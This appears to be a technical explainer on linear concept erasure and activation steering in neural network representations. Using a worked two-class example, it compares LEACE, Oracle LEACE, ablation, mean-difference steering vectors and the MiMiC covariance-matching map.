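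*LEACE* illustrates this with an example in its appendix. The first coordinate is $-1$ or $1$ at random, the label is independently $-1$ or $1$, and the second coordinate is their sum. The data are four points: $(1, 2)$, $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(-1, -2)$. All the information about the label is in the second coordinate. The orthogonal projection that changes the data least sets that coordinate to zero, which moves the points by a mean squared distance of 2. The oblique map subtracts only the label's contribution, setting the second coordinate equal to the first. This moves every point by exactly one unit, so the mean squared distance is 1.

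We can also split the cost into a part that no affine eraser can avoid and a part that depends on the map. A map that ignores the labels and satisfies $A\delta = 0$ must close the gap between the means, and with the overall mean held fixed this alone costs $p(1-p)\|\delta\|^2$. In the running example that is 1. The rest is movement inside the classes, which has nothing to do with the difference between them: 1 for LEACE and 2 for the orthogonal projection. (An eraser that knows the labels can avoid this second part entirely.)

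For centred data, the two costs are

$$\text{LEACE: } \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}, \qquad \text{orthogonal: } \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma\,\delta}{\|\delta\|^2}.$$

Orthogonal projection and LEACE produce the same mean squared change in the representations only when $\delta$ lies along one of the principal axes of the pooled data, in which case the two maps are identical. The difference can be large if the variances along the axes are very unequal. Suppose the variance is 100 along one axis and 1 along the other, and $\delta$ points halfway between them. The mean squared change is then 50.5 for orthogonal projection and about 2 for LEACE.

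A drawback of oblique projections is that they lengthen some vectors. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) works out the trade-off for two features along unit vectors $u$ and $v$ with $u \cdot v = \rho$. Removing $v$ by orthogonal projection shortens $u$ to length $\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$. Another linear map can send $v$ to zero and leave $u$ unchanged, but it must stretch some vector by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$. The LEACE map of the running example is one such map. It leaves the diagonal $(1, 1)$ unchanged and sends $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 1)$, stretching it by a factor of 1.41, the smallest possible for $\rho = 0.71$. With $\rho = 0.99$ the factor would be at least 7.

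The same paper points out that LEACE was not designed to protect a second feature. It minimizes the average change to the data, but a feature close to $\delta$ can still be damaged.

### When ordinary ablation is the smallest edit

Steering practitioners who want to suppress a behaviour often use a simpler formula, which goes by the name of *ablation* or directional ablation. They take a vector $s$ along the difference in means and remove each representation's component along it:

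$$h \mapsto h - (h \cdot s)\,s.$$

Gaintseva and colleagues prove by substitution that this is a special case of LEACE. They assume zero mean, which makes the constant $b$ zero, and identity covariance, which makes the whitening matrix $W$ the identity. The formula then reduces to $x - (u \cdot x)u$, where $u = \delta/\|\delta\|$ is the difference in means rescaled to length 1.

The rescaling is essential. Gaintseva and colleagues define $s$ as the difference in means and call normalisation optional, but their proof uses the normalised vector. If $s$ has length $L$, the formula multiplies the component along $s$ by $1 - L^2$, which is zero only for $L = 1$. In the running example, using $\delta = (2, 0)$ without rescaling would send $x_1$ to $x_1 - 4x_1 = -3x_1$. The class means would swap sides and end up three times as far apart.

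The two maps agree when the data has identity covariance and zero mean, but they also agree under the weaker conditions that $\delta$ lies along a principal axis of the data and the overall mean has no component along $\delta$. A practitioner can check both of these conditions with the statistics that LEACE requires. If the first fails, ablation with a unit vector still equalises the class means and guards the concept against linear probes, but it moves the data further than necessary. The corollary therefore shows that a common heuristic is optimal for a particular kind of data, but not for the representations of a language model, which have not been standardised beforehand.

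### Zero and the mean as reference points

Ablation makes another error if the mean has a component along $\delta$. It sets every representation's component along $\delta$ to zero, whereas the edit derived above sets it to its mean. Both edits make the class means equal, so a linear probe cannot detect the error.

Suppose we shift the whole running example ten units to the right, so that the class means are $(9, 0)$ and $(11, 0)$. The shift does not affect $\delta$ or any covariance. Three edits then compare as follows:

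| Edit | Result for $(x_1, x_2)$ | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Set the first coordinate to zero | $(0, x_2)$ | 103 |
| Set the first coordinate to its mean | $(10, x_2)$ | 3 |
| LEACE | $(10 + x_2, x_2)$ | 2 |

The extra 100 in the first row is the term $\|c\|^2$ from the derivation. It comes from moving the whole dataset ten units to the left, which is 5.8 standard deviations of the first coordinate. Later layers then receive inputs unlike any they processed in training. *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) makes the general point that nothing justifies treating the zero vector as the point where a concept is absent, since typical activations often lie far from it.

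This matters for experiments that ablate a concept to test whether a model needs it. If performance drops, the cause may be the missing concept or the displacement of the whole dataset. Removing a random direction as a control does not separate the two. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the mean, so removing it displaces the data very little. Using the mean as the reference point avoids the displacement.

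The mean, however, depends on the sample. If 90% of the original running example belonged to class 0, LEACE would send $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_2 - 0.8,\, x_2)$. Only the constant changes. The matrix stays the same because both classes have the same covariance, so the class shares don't affect the direction of $w$. An eraser fitted on a balanced dataset therefore shifts the average representation when applied to text in which the concept is rare, even though it preserves the mean of the data it was fitted on.

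### LEACE in a trained network

The original gender test on BERT in 2023 also included INLP and RLACE, which searches for a projection by gradient descent. Only *LEACE* reduced gender prediction to chance with a small edit. RLACE came close, but LEACE ran about a hundred times faster.

The formula also works when the label is a number instead of a class, but it then guarantees only that no linear probe predicts the number with a smaller squared error than the best constant does. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) uses this version to erase a quantity, $\Delta m_r$, from the output of an early block of the network. On held-out data, a linear probe explained 90.3% of the variance of this quantity before the edit, and a newly trained probe explained essentially none afterward.

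Within one attention sub-layer of the edit, a linear probe could again recover $\Delta m_r$ nearly as well as in the unedited model. The later computation must have rebuilt a linear encoding from information that the edit had left in some other form, either nonlinear or spread across tokens. The edit also lowered the linear decodability of redshift, a different property, by 0.105 immediately afterwards and by 0.054 after the encoder. An eraser fitted to randomly shuffled values of $\Delta m_r$ lowered it by only 0.011 after the encoder.

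*LEACE* proposes one way to address the rebuilding problem, called *concept scrubbing*, which erases the concept at every layer. We fit an eraser on the first layer, apply it, pass the edited representations to the second layer, fit a new eraser there, and so on. The order matters because each edit changes the distribution of representations in all later layers, so erasers fitted separately on the unedited model might no longer remove the concept.

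The researchers also compared oblique with orthogonal projection by scrubbing part-of-speech information from seven language models and measuring the loss in predicting text, in bits per byte. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the loss was 0.69 both without any edit and after removing random directions. It rose to 1.73 with LEACE, the oblique projection, and to 3.24 with spectral attribute removal (SAL), which removes the same subspace by orthogonal projection. A predictor that uses only token frequencies has a loss of 2.90. SAL increased the loss more than LEACE did in all seven models.

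This is good evidence that the smaller edit preserves more of the information a model uses, but weaker evidence about oblique projection in particular, because SAL, unlike LEACE, both ignores the correlations between features and has no constant term. Some of SAL's damage may therefore come from projecting around zero instead of the mean. The comparison did not include an orthogonal projection around the mean, which would have separated the two effects.

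The edit adds no computation when the model runs because, as Gaintseva and colleagues observe, an affine map can be merged into the linear layer that precedes it. If that layer computes $Mh + m$, the edited layer computes $AMh + (Am + b)$, which has the same form and size. Affine maps also commute with averaging, so erasing the concept from every token's vector and then taking the mean gives the same result as erasing it from the mean.

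### Weak correlations and labels with many components

LEACE removes a weak correlation with the label as thoroughly as a strong one. The projection depends on the direction of $v$ but not its length, so LEACE removes a whole direction even for a tiny nonzero difference in means.

If we move the class means of the running example to $(-0.01, 0)$ and $(0.01, 0)$ and keep the within-class covariance the same, the classes overlap almost completely, but LEACE is still the map $(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (x_2, x_2)$. The mean squared size of this edit is 1.0001, of which only 0.0001 comes from closing the gap between the means. If the means were equal, the best map would be the identity. The size of the edit therefore approaches 1 as the gap shrinks, then drops to 0 when the gap closes.

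In a finite sample the gap is almost never exactly zero, so LEACE removes a direction even when the label is pure noise. This can have little effect in a representation with hundreds of directions. As a control, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* fitted the eraser to shuffled $\Delta m_r$ values. A probe for the true $\Delta m_r$ still explained 90.2% of its variance after the erasure, compared with 90.3% before.

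Labels with many components are a bigger problem, because erasing each independent component can remove another direction. Suppose the running example had three classes in the plane, with means that do not lie on one line. Then $A$ must send two linearly independent differences between class means to zero. Only the zero matrix does that, so LEACE maps every point to the overall mean.

Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, give an exact example in which most of the loss is plainly unwanted. They study medical models and ask what a model can learn from raw data beyond the features that clinicians look at. One could try to answer this by treating the clinicians' features as the concept and erasing all of them from the raw representation. In their example both sets of features have four coordinates. The first raw coordinate is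 identical to its clinical counterpart, the second has a correlation of 0.7 with its counterpart, and the last two have correlations of only 0.3. The covariance between the two sets is

$$\Sigma_{XZ} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.7 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.003 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0.006 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix is invertible, so $A\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$ forces $A$ to be zero. This completely removes the last two raw coordinates, which the clinical features barely capture and the researchers wanted to keep. The entries 0.003 and 0.006 are small partly because these coordinates have little variance, but the outcome would be the same for any nonzero correlation.

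A map that also uses the clinical features when applied can do better. Ordinary regression predicts the raw coordinates from the clinical features and subtracts the prediction, which leaves 91% of the variance of each weakly correlated factor recoverable. But this edit is label-dependent, and it also leaves 51% of the variance recoverable for the factor the researchers wanted to remove, which has the 0.7 correlation.

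Their method uses the whitening and projection of LEACE but removes only the directions whose correlation with the clinical features reaches a chosen threshold. Any threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 removes the first two coordinates in the example and leaves the last two intact. Unlike LEACE, this edit does not achieve linear guardedness, because a linear probe can still use the two remaining coordinates to predict their clinical counterparts better than a constant would.

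## Steering by moving one class mean onto another

LEACE applies the same edit to every representation, whatever its label. Steering, as Singh and colleagues define it, uses the labels to move only the source class. The smallest edit that moves the source mean onto the target mean is a translation by the difference between them. If both classes may move, the same argument gives an eraser that changes the representations less than LEACE does, and erasure and steering are then members of one family of edits.

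### The cheapest way to move one class

Let class 0 be the source and class 1 the target, with means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$. Singh and colleagues show in Proposition 4.1 that, among all affine maps applied only to class 0 that move its mean onto $\mu_1$, the translation $x \mapsto x + \delta$, with $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, makes the smallest mean squared change.

The proof needs only one identity. Let $S = f(X) - X$ be the shift that a map $f$ gives to a random member of class 0. For any random vector,

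$$\mathbb{E}\,\|S\|^2 = \|\mathbb{E}\,S\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|S - \mathbb{E}\,S\|^2.$$

The constraint requires the average shift to be $\mu_1 - \mu_0 = \delta$, so the first term is always $\|\delta\|^2$. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if every point moves by the same vector. The minimum is therefore $\|\delta\|^2$, and translation by $\delta$ attains it. This argument doesn't assume that $f$ is affine, so no nonlinear map does better.

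Singh and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers instead and arrive at the condition $A\Sigma_0 = \Sigma_0$. If class 0 varies in every direction, this forces $A = I$. If it doesn't, $A$ can do anything to the directions without variance, since no two members of the class differ along them. (Their appendix writes the solutions as $A = I + (I - P)M$, where $P$ projects onto the directions in which the class varies and $M$ is arbitrary. The last two factors should be in the opposite order.)

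In the running example, every member of class 0 moves two units to the right, a squared distance of 4. Class 0 is half the data, so the mean squared change over both classes is 2.

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) derives the same vector from paired data. Suppose each text without the concept has a partner that shows it, and the two representations always differ by one constant vector $v^*$. In this idealised case, the mean of the paired differences equals $v^*$, and adding it moves each representation onto its partner's. Other common methods often don't recover $v^*$. One of them uses the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction in which they vary most and need not be the direction they share. If the differences vary from pair to pair, adding their mean still moves one class mean onto the other, but individual representations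 can land far from their partners'.

### The usual steering vector is a different edit

Singh and colleagues present the proposition as a theoretical justification for steering vectors. It justifies them only if the vector is added to members of class 0 alone, but common practice has no such restriction. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes the standard method as adding the scaled difference in means to the model's hidden states at each generation step.

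In the running example, adding $\delta$ to every input moves the class means from $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$. The means are as far apart as before, so the edit violates the proposition's constraint, and its mean squared change is 4 instead of 2. The two edits are the same only when all inputs belong to the source class. An engineer who steers only prompts that would otherwise lead to abuse may nearly meet this condition at the start of a reply. But once the model has begun to write civilly, its representations may already lie near the target mean, and adding $\delta$ again would push them past it.

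The identity above shows that, of all edits that move the overall mean by $\delta$, adding $\delta$ to every representation makes the smallest mean squared change. This is true for any vector $\delta$, so this least-squares problem gives no reason to choose the difference in means as the unconditional vector.

Suppose instead that we want a single affine map for all inputs that brings the class 0 mean onto $\mu_1$, and we do not mind where class 1 goes. Adding $\delta$ is not the cheapest map even then. In the running example, the cheapest is

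$$x \mapsto x + \tfrac{2}{3}\left(1 - \tfrac{x_1 - x_2}{2}\right)\delta,$$

which moves the class 0 mean by $\delta$ and the class 1 mean by only $\delta/3$. It costs about 2.67. The saving comes from the probe score $x_1 - x_2$, which lets the map move points less when they look like members of class 1.

Another option is to keep the vector constant but choose one that hardly affects the other class. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026) attempts this in a network that generates pairs of muons, aiming to shift one class of pairs and leave the rest unchanged. The paper calls the difference in means a strong baseline but not the best choice here. The difference in means optimises only the average response of each class, so strong responses from single pairs in opposite directions can cancel out in that average. The paper's own criterion penalises both the average and the spread of the responses in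 the class that should not change.

### One family from erasure to steering

Now let both classes move. By the same identity, the cheapest way to give a class a required average shift is to translate it, so we only have to choose two vectors. Move class 0 by $t\delta$ and class 1 by $-(1-t)\delta$. For every value of $t$, the class means meet at $\mu_0 + t\delta$. If $p$ is the share of class 1, the mean squared change is

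$$(1-p)\,t^2\|\delta\|^2 + p\,(1-t)^2\|\delta\|^2 = \|\delta\|^2\left[\,p(1-p) + (t-p)^2\,\right].$$

The term $p(1-p)\|\delta\|^2$ is the unavoidable cost of closing the gap. The other term is the squared distance by which the overall mean moves, since that mean shifts by $(t-p)\delta$. At $t = p$ the overall mean stays in place and the edit is as cheap as it can be; this is erasure. At $t = 1$ only class 0 moves, which is one-way steering towards class 1, and at $t = 0$ only class 1 moves. (Class means that meet away from the line through $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ would only add to the cost.)

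The cheapest member of the family is *Oracle LEACE*, the label-dependent eraser that EleutherAI derived at about the same time as Singh and colleagues proved their proposition:

$$x \mapsto x + (p - z)\,\delta.$$

"Oracle" means that the edit needs the true label $z$ of each input. EleutherAI derives it by regression, which also covers labels with more than two values. Treat each coordinate of $X$, after centring, as a vector in a space of random variables, where two variables are perpendicular if they are uncorrelated. The closest variable to a coordinate that is uncorrelated with the label is then its orthogonal projection, which is the residual from regressing the coordinate on the label. A probe predicts the label from the representation, but this regression runs the other way. For class labels its best prediction is the class mean, so the eraser subtracts the class mean from each point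 and adds back the overall mean:

$$x \mapsto x - \mu_z + \mu.$$

This makes a large difference when there are many classes. In the earlier example with three classes in the plane, LEACE maps every point to the overall mean, while the oracle eraser moves the three clouds on top of one another without changing their shapes.

The class shares decide how far apart erasure and steering are. The running example with equally common classes, and with class 1 making up a tenth of the data, gives these costs:

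| Share of class 1 | Edit | Shift of class 0 | Shift of class 1 | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Erasure ($t = 0.5$) | $0.5\,\delta$ | $-0.5\,\delta$ | 1.00 |
| 50% | Steering to class 1 ($t = 1$) | $\delta$ | none | 2.00 |
| 50% | Steering to class 0 ($t = 0$) | none | $-\delta$ | 2.00 |
| 10% | Erasure ($t = 0.1$) | $0.1\,\delta$ | $-0.9\,\delta$ | 0.36 |
| 10% | Steering to class 1 ($t = 1$) | $\delta$ | none | 3.60 |
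| 10% | Steering to class 0 ($t = 0$) | none | $-\delta$ | 0.40 |

Suppose class 1 is abusive text and makes up a tenth of the data. Erasure then moves its mean nine tenths of the way to the civil mean, and steering it the whole way changes the representations only slightly more. In this case, the objection that erasing toxicity merges the classes in the wrong place is much weaker. If the dataset is balanced, erasure merges the class means halfway between their original positions. Where erasure puts the abusive mean therefore depends on the proportion of abusive examples in the dataset, whereas steering always moves it to the civil mean.

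Every edit in the family makes the class means coincide. Moving each class by the full $\delta$ towards the other goes further in the same direction and swaps the means.

### What the labels are worth

In the running example, Oracle LEACE costs 1 and LEACE costs 2. To find the difference in general, let $\Sigma_w$ be the average within-class covariance and define

$$D^2 = \delta^\top \Sigma_w^{-1}\delta.$$

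This is the squared *Mahalanobis distance* between the classes. $D$ is the distance between the class means along the best probe, in within-class standard deviations, and it equals 2 in the running example. Since $\Sigma = \Sigma_w + p(1-p)\delta\delta^\top$, the standard formula for inverting such a sum gives

$$\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \frac{D^2}{1 + p(1-p)D^2}.$$

Substituting this into the cost of LEACE splits it into two parts:

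$$\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta} = p(1-p)\|\delta\|^2 + \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{D^2}.$$

The first part is the size of the change the oracle eraser makes, and the second is the additional change needed when the labels are unknown. In the running example, the first is 1 and the second is $4/4 = 1$.

The ratio $\|\delta\|^2/D^2$ is the within-class variance along $\delta$ that remains after the best linear prediction from the perpendicular directions. It doesn't change when the class means move further apart along the same line, because $\|\delta\|^2$ and $D^2$ grow in proportion. In the running example, the first coordinate has a variance of 2 within each class, and the second coordinate accounts for half of it. LEACE deletes the other half, although it has nothing to do with the concept. This is why LEACE still made a large edit when the class means were almost equal.

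EleutherAI's *Free Form LEACE* describes a case in between, where the edit may be any function of the representation but has no access to the label. The best such eraser relies on $P(Z = 1 \mid x)$, the probability of class 1 given the representation. For a binary label, all three erasers then have the same form:

$$x \mapsto x - \frac{\hat z - p}{R^2}\,\delta,$$

where $\hat z$ is a prediction of the label and $R^2$ is the share of the label's variance that this prediction explains. The mean squared change is $p(1-p)\|\delta\|^2/R^2$. If the classes in the running example are normally distributed, the costs are:

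| Eraser | Prediction $\hat z$ | $R^2$ | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | Best linear prediction | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Free-form | $P(Z = 1 \mid x)$ | 0.55 | 1.82 |
| Oracle | True label | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Nonlinearity helps little here, and most of the difference between LEACE and the oracle comes from the oracle's access to the label. The free-form eraser is also hard to use because it requires estimating $P(Z = 1 \mid x)$ in a space with hundreds of dimensions. EleutherAI suggests training a neural network on a large dataset to do this.

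Dividing by $R^2$ compensates for imperfect predictions. The average prediction is exactly $R^2$ higher in class 1 than in class 0, so without the division the edit would close only that fraction of the gap. The same problem arises when experimenters replace the true label with a classifier's guess, as they often must. In the running example, the best threshold classifies 84% of each class correctly. If we add $\delta$ to every point that it assigns to class 0, we move 84% of class 0 but also 16% of class 1. The class means end up at $(0.68, 0)$ and $(1.32, 0)$, which leaves about a third of the original gap.

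Edits made without labels can also be unstable. In early concept-scrubbing experiments, the norms of the representations diverged at certain layers of some models, because an oblique projection can lengthen vectors. *LEACE* fixes this by mixing the oblique projection with an orthogonal one, just enough to keep the total variance from rising. The mixture still erases the concept, since both projections send $\delta$ to zero. Oracle LEACE avoids this problem because translating a class cannot stretch it.

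### How a label-dependent edit can give the label away

Because the oracle eraser uses the label, it can also write the label into the data. EleutherAI therefore advises against training deep networks on representations edited this way and recommends ordinary LEACE instead.

The *mutual information* between $X$ and $Z$ measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Z$, however we extract that information. LEACE computes its output $r(X)$ from $X$ alone, so if a classifier $h$ can predict the label from $r(x)$, then $h(r(x))$ predicts it equally well from the unedited $x$. The mutual information between $r(X)$ and $Z$ therefore cannot exceed that between $X$ and $Z$, a result known as the *data processing inequality*. The inequality does not apply to Oracle LEACE, whose output depends on $Z$ directly.

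When the edit $r$ is affine, a network whose first layer is linear can absorb $r$ into that layer. The same architecture can therefore match, on the original data, any accuracy it reaches on data edited with LEACE. This limits the accuracy a network can reach on the edited data, but not how quickly it trains.

A label-dependent edit doesn't always leak. If the classes are normally distributed with equal covariances, the oracle eraser makes their distributions identical. Leaks arise when the data have fixed reference points that the edit moves by a different amount in each class. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of images, whose pixel values all lie between fixed limits and so fill a box. Applying a different map to each class gives each one a differently shaped box, which an expressive network can recognise. Even a translation can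 leak the class, as in the earlier example, where shifting whole-number values gave each class its own decimal digit.

Quirke and Belrose trained image classifiers from scratch on edited datasets. LEACE slowed learning and raised the final loss for every architecture and dataset they tried. They also tested QLEACE, a label-dependent eraser that equalises the class covariances as well as the means. Simple feedforward networks generally learned even more slowly on data edited with QLEACE than with LEACE. Swin and ConvNeXt, which are more sophisticated architectures, also did badly at first on QLEACE-edited images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. After about 16 epochs (passes through the training data), their loss dropped sharply and ended below that of models trained on unedited images.

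So the leak exists, but its importance depends on the network that processes the data. These experiments support the mechanism behind EleutherAI's warning, but they don't show how much Oracle LEACE leaks. They used QLEACE, which reshapes each class as well as shifting it and so probably leaves stronger traces.

A network in training can adapt to these marks, but a frozen model cannot, and EleutherAI suspects that Oracle LEACE is most useful for frozen models. This is plausible but remains a conjecture. Guessing the labels from $X$ removes the leak, because the whole edit is then a function of $X$ and the data processing inequality applies again. However, the class means then do not fully match, as calculated above.

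### The best direction in the worst case

An argument in an EleutherAI blog post that preceded Oracle LEACE partly justifies adding the difference in means to every input, which Proposition 4.1 does not. The argument concerns a practitioner who does not know how the model itself encodes the concept. The labels may contain errors, or the model may rely on a related concept $Z'$ instead of $Z$. For example, a dataset about truth may label common misconceptions as true.

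Suppose the model computes its own concept as a linear score $\eta(x) = \beta \cdot x + \alpha$, where $\beta$ is unknown. We assume only that this score predicts our labels $Z$ with a lower expected loss than any constant predictor. EleutherAI calls such a predictor *admissible*. The loss must be convex and *monotonic*, meaning that a higher score never increases the loss on class 1 and never reduces it on class 0. Cross-entropy meets both conditions.

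The first theorem is that every admissible predictor satisfies $\beta \cdot \delta > 0$, which places $\beta$ in a half-space. To prove this, suppose $\beta \cdot \delta \le 0$. Then the average score in class 1 is no higher than in class 0.

1. By Jensen's inequality, the expected loss is at least what it would be if every input had the average score of its class.
2. Replacing both class averages with the overall average cannot increase the loss, because it raises the score of class 1 or leaves it unchanged, and does the opposite to class 0.
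3. The result is the loss of a constant predictor, which is at least the trivially attainable loss. The original predictor was therefore not admissible.

Conversely, any $\beta$ with $\beta \cdot \delta > 0$ becomes admissible if we multiply it by a suitable positive number and choose the right constant. Under cross-entropy, this follows from the derivative used earlier to prove that guardedness implies equal means. If we start from the best constant predictor and increase the weights along $\beta$, the loss initially falls at the rate $p(1-p)\,\beta \cdot \delta$. EleutherAI states the converse for every convex monotonic loss, but it fails in the earlier hinge-loss example, where no linear predictor beats the best constant even though the class means differ.

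In the running example, $\beta \cdot \delta > 0$ only requires the first weight to be positive. The best probe, $x_1 - x_2$, meets this condition, but so do $x_1 + 2x_2$ and even $x_1 + 100x_2$, which classifies only 50.4% of the data correctly. Admissibility is a very weak assumption, so the argument applies widely but is limited in what it can prove.

Adding $a u$ to a representation, where $u$ is a unit vector and $a > 0$, changes the score by $a\,u \cdot \beta$. If we knew $\beta$, the best $u$ would point along it. Since we don't, EleutherAI looks for the direction with the best worst case:

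$$\max_{\|u\| = 1}\;\; \inf_{\beta\ \text{admissible}}\; u \cdot \beta.$$

By the half-space theorem, moving along $u = \delta/\|\delta\|$ raises every admissible score. For any other unit direction $u$, some $\beta$ has $\beta \cdot \delta > 0$ but $u \cdot \beta < 0$. This $\beta$ can be rescaled to be admissible, and if the model's concept score used it, the edit would lower that score.

Some practitioners steer along the weights of a trained probe, a method that *When is Your LLM Steerable?* lists alongside the difference in means. In the running example, the best probe points along $(1, -1)$. If the model computes its own concept as $x_1 + 2x_2$, adding $(1, -1)$ lowers that score by 1, while adding $\delta = (2, 0)$ raises it by 2. The best direction for predicting our labels can therefore be a bad direction for changing what the model represents.

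The theorem guarantees only the sign of the effect. EleutherAI looks for a lower bound on the change in the score, but the theorem's bound is zero. Because the loss is convex, an admissible predictor stays admissible as we shrink its weights towards zero and move its constant towards the best constant predictor. The change can therefore be arbitrarily small. Fixing the length of $\beta$ doesn't help, because $\beta$ can be almost perpendicular to $\delta$. For the score $x_1 + 100x_2$, a step along $\delta$ has only a hundredth of the effect of an equally long step along $\beta$.

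A guarantee about size requires a stronger assumption, namely that the model's score predicts our labels reasonably well. Suppose the classes are equally common and the score has a cross-entropy of at most $\ell$, with $\ell < \log 2$. We can again replace all scores with their class averages, which differ by $\beta \cdot \delta$. The loss is then smallest if the two averages lie symmetrically around zero, so

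$$\ell \ge \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta \cdot \delta/2}\right), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \beta \cdot \delta \ge -2\log\left(e^{\ell} - 1\right).$$

Adding $\delta$ to any input raises the score by $\beta \cdot \delta$. With $\ell = 0.5$, the increase is at least 0.87. If the classes in the running example are normal and the model uses the best probe, its loss is about 0.356. The bound is then 1.70, while the actual increase is 4. As $\ell$ approaches $\log 2$, the bound shrinks to zero, in line with the theorem.

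Both guarantees apply to a linear score at the edited layer. Later layers compute nonlinear functions of the edited vector, so a higher score may not produce the intended change in the output, especially if a large step moves the vector outside the range that occurred in training.

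## Matching covariances as well as means

A translation moves a class without changing its shape. If two classes differ in spread, or in how their coordinates are correlated, the difference remains after a translation matches their means, and a nonlinear classifier or a later layer of the network can use it. Singh and colleagues therefore derive a second steering map, which gives the source class both the mean and the covariance of the target class.

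### What mean matching leaves behind

The running example hides the problem because both classes have the same covariance. Suppose instead that class 0 is a round cloud, still centred at $(-1, 0)$:

$$\Sigma_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding $\delta = (2, 0)$ to class 0 puts both means at $(1, 0)$, so the classes satisfy linear guardedness. But class 0 is still round, while class 1 stretches from lower left to upper right. If both classes are normally distributed, the best classifier predicts class 1 for points whose offset $(u, v)$ from the shared mean has $v$ between $0$ and $2u$. These points form two opposite wedges, and the classifier is right for about 65% of each class.

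Quirke and Belrose extend the theory of guardedness to predictors whose score is a polynomial of degree $N$ in the coordinates of $X$. If the average of every product of up to $N$ coordinates is the same in all classes, no such predictor has a lower expected convex loss than the best constant predictor. The proof again uses Jensen's inequality, since the average score in a class depends only on these averages. The converse holds for cross-entropy. For $N = 2$, the condition is that the classes have equal means and equal covariances, so matching both extends the guarantee from linear to quadratic predictors. As before, the guarantee applies to the loss, not the accuracy.

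### The MiMiC map

Singh and colleagues call their map *MiMiC*, short for Minimally Modified Counterfactuals. Their Proposition 4.2 assumes that both covariance matrices have full rank, meaning that each class varies in every direction. Among the affine maps that act only on class 0 and give it the mean and covariance of class 1, the one with the smallest mean squared change is

$$f(x) = \mu_1 + A(x - \mu_0), \qquad A = \Sigma_0^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma_0^{1/2}\,\Sigma_1\,\Sigma_0^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\Sigma_0^{-1/2}.$$

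The map subtracts the source mean, multiplies by $A$ and adds the target mean. This changes the covariance from $\Sigma_0$ to $A\Sigma_0A^\top$, so matching the target covariance requires $A\Sigma_0A^\top = \Sigma_1$. In one dimension, this becomes $a^2\sigma_0^2 = \sigma_1^2$, so $a = \sigma_1/\sigma_0$, the square root of the ratio of the variances.

With matrices, we look for a solution that is symmetric and positive definite, which means that it stretches or shrinks the cloud along perpendicular axes and does not rotate it. Multiplying $A\Sigma_0A = \Sigma_1$ by $\Sigma_0^{1/2}$ on both sides gives

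$$\left(\Sigma_0^{1/2}A\,\Sigma_0^{1/2}\right)^2 = \Sigma_0^{1/2}\,\Sigma_1\,\Sigma_0^{1/2}.$$

The left side is now a perfect square and the right side is known. We take the square root of both sides, then multiply on the left and right by $\Sigma_0^{-1/2}$ to get the formula for $A$. Only the source covariance has to be inverted, and a version of the result that Quirke and Belrose cite assumes full rank only for the source.

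Many other matrices also satisfy the covariance constraint. If both classes have identity covariance, any rotation about the mean does. The requirement of least change is what selects one solution. (The appendix of Singh and colleagues claims that the constraints alone determine the matrix and that the problem is convex. Neither claim is correct: if $A$ satisfies the covariance constraint then so does $-A$, but their average, the zero matrix, doesn't. The formula itself is right.)

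To see why the symmetric solution is cheapest, let $u$ be a source point minus the source mean, and $v$ the edited point minus the target mean. Write $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ for the sum of the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$, which is the total variance. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(X) - X\|^2 = \|\delta\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_0 + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[u \cdot v].$$

The constraints fix everything except the last term, so the best edit makes $\mathbb{E}[u \cdot v]$ as large as possible. Expanding $\|A^{1/2}u - A^{-1/2}v\|^2 \ge 0$ gives

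$$2\,u \cdot v \;\le\; u^\top A u + v^\top A^{-1} v.$$

The average of the right-hand side is $\mathrm{tr}(A\Sigma_0) + \mathrm{tr}(A^{-1}\Sigma_1)$. The two terms are equal because $A^{-1}\Sigma_1 = \Sigma_0A$. Hence $\mathbb{E}[u \cdot v]$ is at most $\mathrm{tr}(A\Sigma_0)$, and it reaches this value only if $v = Au$. The argument does not assume that the edit is affine, so no nonlinear map that matches the mean and covariance can achieve a smaller mean squared distance between the original and edited representations.

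For the round class 0, $\Sigma_0$ is the identity and the formula reduces to the square root of $\Sigma_1$:

$$A = \frac{1}{\sqrt 5}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.34 & 0.45 \\ 0.45 & 0.89 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The square of this matrix is $\Sigma_1$. The matrix scales the cloud by 1.62 along $(0.85, 0.53)$ and by 0.62 at right angles to that. The point $(0, 1)$ is offset from the class 0 mean by $(1, 1)$. MiMiC changes this offset to $(1.79, 1.34)$, which moves the point to $(2.79, 1.34)$. The translation moves it to $(2, 1)$.

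Several edits that give class 0 the right mean compare as follows:

| Edit of class 0 | Matches covariance? | Mean squared change in class 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Translation by $\delta$ | no | 4.00 |
| MiMiC | yes | 4.53 |
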